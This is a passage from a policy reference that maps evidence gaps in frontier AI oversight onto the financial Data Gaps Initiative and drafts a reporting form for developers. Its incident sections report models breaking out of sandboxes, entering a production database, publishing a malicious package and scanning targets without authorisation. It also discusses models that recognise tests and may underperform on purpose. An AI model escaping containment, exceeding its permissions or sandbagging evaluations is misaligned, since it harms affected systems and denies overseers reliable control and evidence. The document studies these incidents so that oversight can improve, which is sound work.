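The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the older of the two reviews. Its second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). More than 30 writers, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed research published before December 2025. Outside specialists, nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and representatives of industry and civil society commented on drafts. Each section of the report lists evidence gaps to guide future research.

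Some gaps concern harm that is already happening. There are many documented cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Other gaps concern harm that may come. The team could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity, or how far practical obstacles still stop people from making biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

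The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel's first output, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), lists seven areas in which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. The panel did not say who has the relevant data, so the last column gives only the likely holders.

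| Area | What the panel could not conclude | Likely holders of relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy | Employers, statistical offices |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on employment will take | Employers, statistical offices |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from non-state groups is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic | Developers, government weapons experts |
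| Environment | How much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle | Data centre operators, developers |
| Supply chain | What the full effects are, from mining to discarded hardware | Chip makers, suppliers of labelled data |
| Rules and commitments | Whether they work in practice | Developers, regulators |
| People and society | How individual use adds up to effects on culture and civic life | Developers, researchers |

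Neither group made anyone responsible for filling a gap, because both are mandated to describe the evidence without recommending policy. The UN panel plans short briefs on some of these subjects, including the environment and the effectiveness of rules. The briefs may clarify what is missing, but a review of published evidence cannot produce data that nobody has collected or released.

The two lists also differ in kind from the 2009 list. IMF and FSB staff consulted people who had needed particular figures in a crisis, so many of the gaps they listed were figures that a bank or statistical office could report. The AI panels started from the research literature, and many of their gaps are research questions that no company could answer in a reporting form, such as whether AI will raise the productivity of a whole economy. A few are closer to the 2009 gaps. Energy and water use, for instance,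 mainly lack a standard method of measurement and reporting.

The UN panel's list of seven areas omits cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. The panel offered the list only as examples and discussed both risks at length elsewhere, but an official who used the list as an agenda would miss some of the risks that concern the panel most. The panel's agreement with the earlier review is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and its members cite his team's work for several of their main claims about testing.

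### When the measurements themselves are unreliable

Frontier AI developers often do not know what their own models can do, because the available tests are poor, whereas a bank's supervisor can usually assume that the bank knows how much it has lent. According to the United Nations panel, models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so these tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The answers may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new questions.

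A harder problem is that models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common since the first edition of their report, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. Finance has a similar problem because banks' balances can jump at the end of a month. A supervisor can choose another reporting date, but nobody has a dependable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

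Some evidence is missing because no one can collect it. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer cannot see how they use it. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it has records of use, but the UN panel found no common standard for analysing them without exposing users' private conversations.

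Most specialised AI tools in biology do not come from the large developers, so officials who collected data only from frontier developers would miss them, much as data collected only from banks leave out non-bank finance. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of Bengio's review, only 3 per cent of the 375 biology tools in a survey had any safeguards, and 23 per cent of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse.

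### What developers must or may report

Reporting was almost entirely voluntary until August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act began to apply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, which is binding. In September 2025, California passed a reporting law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7 countries.

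| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories; the safety chapter covers the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million of annual revenue | Any developer of advanced AI that volunteers |
| Main items | Safety framework, a risk report on each model, serious incidents | Safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from the company's internal use, critical safety incidents | Answers to questions on risk, security, governance and incident handling |
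| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public; incidents and internal-use risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public |
| Timing | Risk report normally before release; first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Model report by release; internal-use risks normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual updates |
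| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Companies may black out sensitive passages; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | Companies decide what to include |
| Legal status | AI Act duties began in August 2025 | Took effect in January 2026 | Voluntary since February 2025 |

The Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. California's law is also less secure, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

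Reports made under the EU and California regimes would be hard to combine. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the EU's safety rules but not California's. The two also define incidents differently. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's list of serious incidents also includes serious damage to property or the environment. An official who added up the two sets of reports would count some events twice and miss others.

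A more basic limitation is that the companies mostly choose what to measure. Both regimes require a developer to describe its tests for dangerous abilities, but neither prescribes one set of tests for every company. Two developers can therefore comply fully and still leave a reader unable to tell whose model is more dangerous. The banks' common data template dealt with this problem by using agreed definitions. The Commission and the Californian office also have no equivalent of the International Data Hub through which each could see what the other's companies had reported.

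The OECD framework covers more subjects but has the weakest obligations. About twenty organisations published answers in its first round, in 2025. The answers are in prose, and the OECD does not audit them. They show how a company says it manages risk, but contain few figures that anyone could combine.

The UN panel acknowledged that the law now requires some disclosures, but concluded that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". That is still a fair description for the results of particular tests, but less so for incidents, because developers in both jurisdictions must now report serious ones.

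### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large, general models that other products build on. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed it around 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies, and the highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

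The December 2025 edition of the index, the latest, covers thirteen companies. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that they averaged 40 out of 100. The average in 2024 was 58. Part of the fall probably comes from changes in the index, since the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A fair comparison would need to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

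According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI's longer article, which has the same title as the Stanford summary, notes that the two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. All thirteen companies published little or nothing about their models' effects on the environment or on society, which are two of the UN panel's seven areas.

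The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking affects them much as the G20's traffic-light tables affect governments, embarrassing the worst performers but having little effect on the rest.

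Customers may have more influence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into their models, such as data and computing power. Business customers often need this information for their own legal and security checks. But four companies are a small sample, and they may differ from the others in other ways, such as having less to lose from revealing their methods.

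The index is a limited guide to missing evidence because it records whether a company has disclosed something publicly, not whether the information is accurate or whether a regulator has it. A company would earn no points for a detailed confidential report to the EU's AI Office. The models in the latest edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also well behind the ones the companies were using by late 2026.

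### AI in the financial system

The FSB has found gaps in the data on AI in finance. In November 2024 it identified several ways AI could make the financial system less stable, including heavy dependence on a few suppliers and many firms trading in the same way because they use similar models. In October 2025 it published a follow-up on how authorities could monitor these risks, and most authorities were still at an early stage of doing so. They relied on surveys, conversations with firms and public data, and lacked the common definitions of AI use needed to compare countries.

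The FSB paid particular attention to suppliers. Suppose one bank uses a fraud detector from one software company, and another bank uses a customer-service assistant from a different company. Both products send their requests to the same AI model, running on the same cloud provider's computers. Each bank lists a different supplier, so neither bank's supervisor can see that one outage would affect both. This is similar to the case of the three banks that had lent to the same insurer, except that here the banks themselves may not know they depend on the same model and cloud provider.

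Supervisors can at least require banks to find out which AI models their suppliers use. Banks can make this disclosure a condition of their contracts, and supervisors can collect the answers. The FSB proposed indicators that authorities could use and encouraged them to align their definitions, but it did not start a compulsory collection. This approach would also cover only AI use in finance. A bank can report which model it depends on, but it has no special knowledge of whether that model could help someone attack a power grid.

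### OpenAI's figures on automated research

If AI speeds up AI research, governments could have less time to prepare for more capable models. AI companies hold most of the evidence on the size of this speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, is a rare attempt to measure it. The company tracked, among other things, how much its staff used AI agents, where researchers spent their time and how many experiments they ran.

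One measure was the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. They are informative about OpenAI but would be hard to compare with another company's. Suppose two companies have equally good agents, with these success rates. The first gives its agents 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, and the second does the reverse. The first would report an overall success rate of 68 per cent and the second 36 per cent.

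The time bands also depend on estimates of human effort, which can be wrong. If a company overestimates by half, a 90-minute task appears to take two and a quarter hours and falls into the first band. Since agents do better on shorter tasks, the company's agents will look more capable than they are. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate even while the agents improve.

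Earlier figures had a similar weakness. In September OpenAI reported that its research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

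OpenAI presented the data as a first step. In its September announcement, *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI*, it said it hoped to "establish a norm of public disclosure" and published the methods behind its measurements. If other companies copied those methods, the figures would become more comparable. But there is no agreed definition of a research task, success or human help, and no one outside OpenAI has the task records needed to recalculate the rates.

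### Incidents in a developer's own records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems on their own. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking the records of its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. In one, a Claude model got into a company's production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets.

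The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. It first used an AI agent to review about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did during a test. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in them, which had happened in January.

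Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. A first filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each such case, it would have found all four only about 6 per cent of the time. But the four came from tests by a single outside company and had the same cause, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would catch other kinds of incident. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and might overlook something that a person or a different company's model would notice.

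Evidence of the January incident was in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone, including Anthropic, recognised it. Even an authority with full power to demand information would not have known to ask for it. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of AI incidents, but these could not include a case that no one had noticed. This type of gap was rare among the banks, which generally knew about their own loans. It is closer to the case of Archegos, whose positions European analysts later found in trade records.

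Existing law might not have helped much. No one is known to have died or been injured in the incidents, so they probably fell outside most of California's definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic disclosed them anyway and told the affected organisations, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting. But it looked for them only after a competitor had made a public disclosure, and it decided how to search, what counted as severe and when to announce the results.

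Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one separate incident that outsiders found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported it on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute had the records because it ran the test itself. Anthropic planned to review its own incidents with METR, but METR would depend on the transcripts that Anthropic gave it.

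### Weaknesses in encryption

The encryption findings disclosed in December 2026 raised a different question, about who should learn of a danger first. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

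On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the discoveries and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting statements unsettled markets that week.

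The two notices may be consistent, because a weakness can be serious for state secrets and harmless for most people in the near future. But a bank, a foreign government or an owner of bitcoin could not check this. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies did not say whether the weakness affected it. They said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were safe, and they brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. This gave other organisations a practical step to take without revealing the weakness.

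The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, The Record reported in December. So at least one other government learned something about the findings, but at Washington's discretion. Most governments use the same encryption and had only the public notices. In the bank data hub, each participating supervisor at least has a vote on who receives a report. No such arrangement existed for these findings, and no rule determined which governments would learn the details or when.

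The findings are more credible because two companies found the weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others could find them. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so the information is also urgent for governments outside the United States.

### Sorting the gaps

These cases can be sorted by what stops an authority from using the evidence.

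| Obstacle | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody measures it | The true size of the biological risk; how people use downloaded models; how models behave when they do not suspect a test |
| Companies or authorities measure it in different ways | How much research agents do; results of safety tests; banks' dependence on AI suppliers |
| A company has it but does not share it | Full test results; records of use; most information on training data |
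| A company tells one government first | The affected encryption and the methods used to break it |

Some gaps belong in more than one row. The results of a company's tests for biological weapons may be incomplete, impossible to compare with a competitor's, and confidential. Sharing them would then solve only the confidentiality problem. The January incident at Anthropic does not fit any row well, because the company had the evidence without knowing it. Developers now produce so many records that they may have a lot of other evidence without knowing it.

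The last row contains only one case, so it is too early to say whether telling one government first will become normal. The other rows have more evidence, though much of it comes from people who want developers to disclose more.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers' strongest reason for secrecy is security. Publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption would give it to criminals, and even the date of a discovery might help a rival estimate how quickly it could repeat the work. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also defended the testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. The security risk justifies keeping the method from the public, but it does not settle whether trusted officials in countries such as France or Japan should have it.

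Misuse is also a concern, because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. A company can often avoid this by publishing the result without the steps, but then outsiders have to trust that the test was a good one, which is why independent evaluators want more than published results. One promising method is to examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. According to the United Nations panel, outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual.

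Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason for withholding some items than others. A description of training data or methods could save a competitor months of work, but it is harder to see how a total for water use or a count of serious incidents would. Bengio and colleagues observed that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and treated this as an obstacle to managing risk. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can publish far more than most do. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so its example does not show how much the same openness would disadvantage OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

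## How a similar exercise for frontier AI would run

Several proposals for overseeing AI borrow from finance, but most begin with the design of a regulator or a set of safety rules. The Data Gaps Initiative started one step earlier, by asking officials what they had not known.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. He wants an American standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms. Those firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed. The body would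 update the tests perhaps every quarter.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Critics pointed to FINRA's record. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved it. Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing.

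The White House considered a similar body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on the draft order had stalled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom had been AI advisers in government, were among the critics who engaged most closely with the design. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the credit ratings that issuers of securities paid for before 2008. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. They also want companies to commit to giving evaluators several years of access, because a company can now decide what evaluators see with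 each release.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to addressing data. Macro-prudential supervisors look for risks across the whole financial system instead of checking one bank at a time. Mehta proposes that developers report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws in models they use internally. A government office would pass each report to a group of specialists with a pre-agreed response plan. The office would also look for problems building up at several developers at once, and safety requirements would tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly.

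In a data-gaps exercise, officials first list the evidence they lack and then find a body to supply each item. Hassabis does not propose one, nor do Mehta or Nguyen and colleagues. Mehta's reporting form, for example, comes from a theory of what could go wrong, and officials would test it afterwards.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from an inquiry by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. About four of them concern evidence: access to models, independent checks of safety claims, proof of safety before release, and incident reporting. The others are mostly missing powers and protections, such as the power to halt a model or compensation for victims, which more data would not provide.

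The procedure below is original to this reference. It applies the steps of the finance programme to AI, and no government has adopted it.

### Who could ask for the list

In 2009 the G20 asked only for proposals. This did not commit any government to collecting data, which probably made the request easy to agree on. A request about AI could also be limited to proposals.

Britain has the best opportunity to start such an exercise, because it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; governments and the public learn about the risks; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Under the second aim, developers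 would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". This is close to a mandate for a data-gaps exercise, but it does not specify which facts developers should report or to whom.

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). In 2009 the staff needed about seven months to turn a request into a list of data gaps. At that speed, they could have a list for frontier AI ready for the summit if the G20 requested it by April 2027. If leaders waited until the summit to request it, the list would arrive in mid-2028, under another country's presidency.

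Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. This weakens Britain's position, because it would be asking other governments to support reporting that it does not itself require.

The United States matters more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. During its own presidency it promoted a different agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which is about productivity and growth. The compact's supporters did encourage voluntary sharing of information, but about training workers and adopting AI (G20 Research Group, 2026). An American government that prefers this agenda might still accept a list of evidence gaps, particularly one that began with cyberattacks.

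The FSB could make a narrower request to banks and their supervisors about cyber risk and shared suppliers, but it has no expertise in biological weapons or in controlling AI systems. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to support the safe release of frontier models, and the FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

The public institutes that test AI models could do the staff work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. These institutes know the technology, but they would also need statisticians, since few people who test models have experience writing definitions that dozens of organisations must apply in the same way.

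All this is unlikely to happen without a crisis. Borio thought that few people would pay for new data in calm times. The third phase of the finance programme is a partial counterexample, because ministers started it without a financial crisis, but most of its gaps were still open in 2025. This suggests that governments might well agree to list the gaps in calm times but be slow to fill them. Times are not entirely calm, however, as in November 2026 the British government was investigating an attack on its welfare department that it suspected AI tools had made possible.

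### Listing what officials need to know

The list should start from decisions officials have to make, because otherwise it will grow to include everything that would be interesting to know. Suppose a developer wants to let an unreleased model run experiments for days with internet access, and an official has to decide whether to object. The official would need to know what the model is allowed to do, how often earlier models exceeded their permissions, whether staff would notice if this one did, and how quickly they could stop it. The developer can check its settings to see what the model is allowed to do, but it may not have a good answer on whether staff would notice a violation.

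Other decisions would produce other questions. A cybersecurity agency has to decide when to warn hospitals and power companies about a new AI ability. A health ministry has to decide how much to spend preparing for an engineered disease. A bank supervisor has to decide whether too many banks depend on the same model.

The next step is to review past incidents, as the FSB reviewed the 2008 financial crisis. For each incident, the reviewers would establish who knew first, who else needed to know, and what they would have done with the information. Kahn describes a suitable case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model off the internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which named GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses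 in the sandbox until it could post there.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of risk. The company concluded that it had to monitor an agent over a whole task, because each step can look harmless even when the sequence is not. A reviewer would therefore add to the list of gaps the share of long tasks that a developer monitors from beginning to end, which nobody outside the developer knows.

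Exercises can reveal gaps that a review of incidents would miss, because a review covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Mehta proposes rehearsing scenarios such as an employee stealing a model, or several developers reaching a dangerous ability at the same time, and measuring how quickly officials respond. The organisers could also record every question that participants asked and nobody could answer. This would show officials some of the information they lack, as the 2008 financial crisis did, but without a real crisis.

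In 2009 the organisers invited no banks to their conference of users. It makes sense to keep developers out of the first AI meeting too, so that officials can state their needs without an argument about cost. But developers should attend a second meeting, because AI officials often do not know what records a developer keeps, as bank supervisors roughly did with banks. They may ask for an expensive new figure when the developer already has a good substitute in its logs.

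### Separating new measures from common forms

Some gaps remain because developers use different definitions, and others because nobody knows how to make the measurement. The staff could sort them by asking whether experts agree on a method and whether source records exist, which are two of the IMF's readiness questions.

| Gap | Agreed method? | Records exist? | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
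| Suppliers that several developers share | Mostly | Yes | A common form |
| Serious incidents | Definitions differ | Yes, for incidents noticed | A common form |
| Internal use of unreleased models | No agreed unit | Yes | A common form, once experts choose a unit |
| Incidents that a developer misses | No | No | A new measure |
| How a model behaves when it does not suspect a test | No | No | A new measure |
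| Whether today's safeguards will work on more capable models | No | No | A new measure |

The unit of measurement matters when companies report their internal use of AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, while Anthropic published the percentage of work led by AI. Both figures suggest heavy use, but they don't show which company relies on AI more.

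The last gap in the table is much harder to fill. In a letter to the prime minister on 29 November, quoted by Faisal, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. A reporting form cannot fill this gap, because developers do not have the evidence to report.

Mehta's formulas are an example of a first attempt at a new measure. One multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach, to estimate how much damage it could do. If two models differ only in reach, one in ordinary use with a reach score of 0.5 is rated 50 times as high as one in a sandbox with a score of 0.01. If the sandboxed model then escapes, as OpenAI's did, its low rating will have understated the damage it could do. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and proposes a minimum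 reach score for highly capable models.

Another formula counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts as 1, and an hour with only the public version counts as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 250 hours of full access score higher (250) than 1,000 hours with the public version (200). Mehta calls the weights placeholders. Until someone has tested them, it would be better to report the hours for each level of access and let readers choose their own weights.

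In the finance programme, most firm deadlines applied to statistics that officials already knew how to produce. An AI exercise should avoid repeating this by giving each gap that needs a new measure a lead body, a budget and a date for reporting progress, even if the attempt has failed.

### A draft form

The home authority in this design is the public body responsible for AI developers headquartered in its country. Each developer would send it the following items every quarter, except for urgent reports of incidents and breaches.

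| Item | Question it answers | Unit | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How much work do unreleased models do, and with what permissions? | Agent sessions, by level of permission | Home authority |
| Incidents | How often do models take serious actions that nobody authorised? | Incidents per million agent sessions, by severity | Home authority |
| Detection | How many incidents does the developer probably miss? | Percentage of sessions monitored; percentage of planted incidents found | Home authority |
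| Evaluation results | How well do models perform dangerous tasks? | Success rate on a common set of tests, with the number of attempts | The country's AI institute |
| Outside testing | How thoroughly have independent experts examined the model? | Expert hours, by level of access | The public |
| Shared suppliers | Which outside failure would affect several developers at once? | Percentage of computing, testing or data from each named supplier | Home authority |
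| Security breaches | Is anyone stealing or tampering with models? | Confirmed breaches; days until discovery | Home authority and cybersecurity agency |
| Unexplained behaviour | What has surprised the developer that no other item covers? | Short description; number of sessions affected | The country's AI institute |

Each item must answer a question that affects a decision. Water use, for instance, is an important gap in the evidence on AI, but environmental agencies would use the data and can collect it from data centres.

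The item on suppliers should cover more than cloud computing. Anthropic's four incidents all came from tests by one outside company, so a mistake by a testing firm can affect every developer that hires it. Mehta's longer list of common links includes shared training data, software tools and staff who move between companies. Developers could take most of the figures from contracts and invoices, which are better sources than surveys. Critics in Enterprise Security Tech's *FSB's AI Oversight Draws Industry Frustration* (2025) say the FSB's monitoring of AI in finance relies too heavily on surveys.

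Whoever drafts the form should publish it for comment, as the FSB did in 2011. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American government did not publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, and that mainly large companies had read it. If the reporting form were handled the same way, the drafters would not hear from small developers and people who build open models, who would have different problems with it.

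### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Suppose that in one quarter developer A's models ran 4 million agent sessions with 12 reported incidents, and developer B's ran 200,000 with 3. A reported four times as many incidents, but B's rate was five times as high, at 15 per million sessions compared with A's 3.

B's rate is imprecise because it depends on only three incidents. One more would raise it to 20 per million. If the two developers' models misbehaved equally often, B would still have three or more of the 15 incidents about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but officials should not rely much on its exact size.

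The result also depends on what counts as a session. B might give each job to a team of 20 agents and record it as one session. If it counted each agent separately, its 200,000 sessions would become 4 million and its rate would fall to 0.75 per million, lower than A's. The form would have to define a session, and auditors would have to watch for developers that split jobs into smaller sessions to lower their rate. A developer whose agents mostly sort email will also look safer than one whose agents test security systems, so officials should compare sessions with similar permissions.

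Even when both developers follow the same definitions, one may notice a larger share of its incidents than the other. A might notice 10 per cent, for example, and B 75 per cent.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 4 million | 200,000 |
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Reported rate per million sessions | 3 | 15 |
| Share of incidents noticed | 10% | 75% |
| Incidents that happened | 120 | 4 |
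| True rate per million sessions | 30 | 20 |

The ranking reverses again, and A is worse than B. With these reported rates, this happens whenever A's chance of noticing an incident is less than a fifth of B's. A regulator that punished high reported rates would punish B for looking carefully, and both developers would learn to look less carefully.

The form therefore needs a separate line for detection. An outside evaluator could plant 40 simulated incidents in each developer's records without saying where. If A found 4 of them and B found 30, officials would have the estimates in the table. These would be rough, because planted incidents may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The alternative is to check a random sample of sessions, but serious incidents are so rare that even 100,000 of A's sessions would contain only about three.

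### Holding the data and deciding who sees them

A national authority could compare developers in its own country, but it would need figures from abroad to see whether a problem was also appearing elsewhere. Sharing those figures would require a common database like the bank data hub, which has no obvious host. The OECD already collects voluntary answers from developers, but it publishes them, so it would need a separate system for confidential data.

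Security is a greater problem than it was for the banks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. The store should therefore contain only figures and short descriptions, not the models themselves, users' conversations or any method for carrying out an attack. A thief could still learn which developer was struggling with security, but could not steal a model or an attack method from the store.

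Nguyen and colleagues also suggest three levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities. For the pooled data, the levels might be:

- **Public:** hours of outside testing, and incident rates for the whole industry
- **Participating authorities:** each named developer's figures, including its suppliers and detection rates
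- **Officials with security clearance:** technical details, which stay with the home authority unless another country needs them to protect itself

There are few frontier developers, so even an industry total could reveal one company's figures, as it could with the banks. The store might have to publish ranges, such as "between 10 and 20 incidents per million sessions".

The bank supervisors' unanimity rule would also work badly for frontier AI. Instead, a developer's home authority could keep a veto over the release of that developer's named figures, while a two-thirds vote would be enough to release a combined report. Most of the G20 has no access to the bank hub, but countries without a frontier developer should receive the combined reports, because people in nearly every country use frontier models.

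Urgent warnings should not wait for any vote. Mehta would have officials look for cases where the same trick for bypassing safeguards works on two developers' models within one reporting period. The participating authorities could agree in advance that the store's staff must warn every authority within a day of finding such a match. The warning would describe the kind of attack and who was at risk, but not how to carry it out.

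### Scoring progress

An AI programme would need two scorecards. One would show whether each government had a legal way to collect each item and had passed it to the store. The other would show whether each developer had reported on time and in full.

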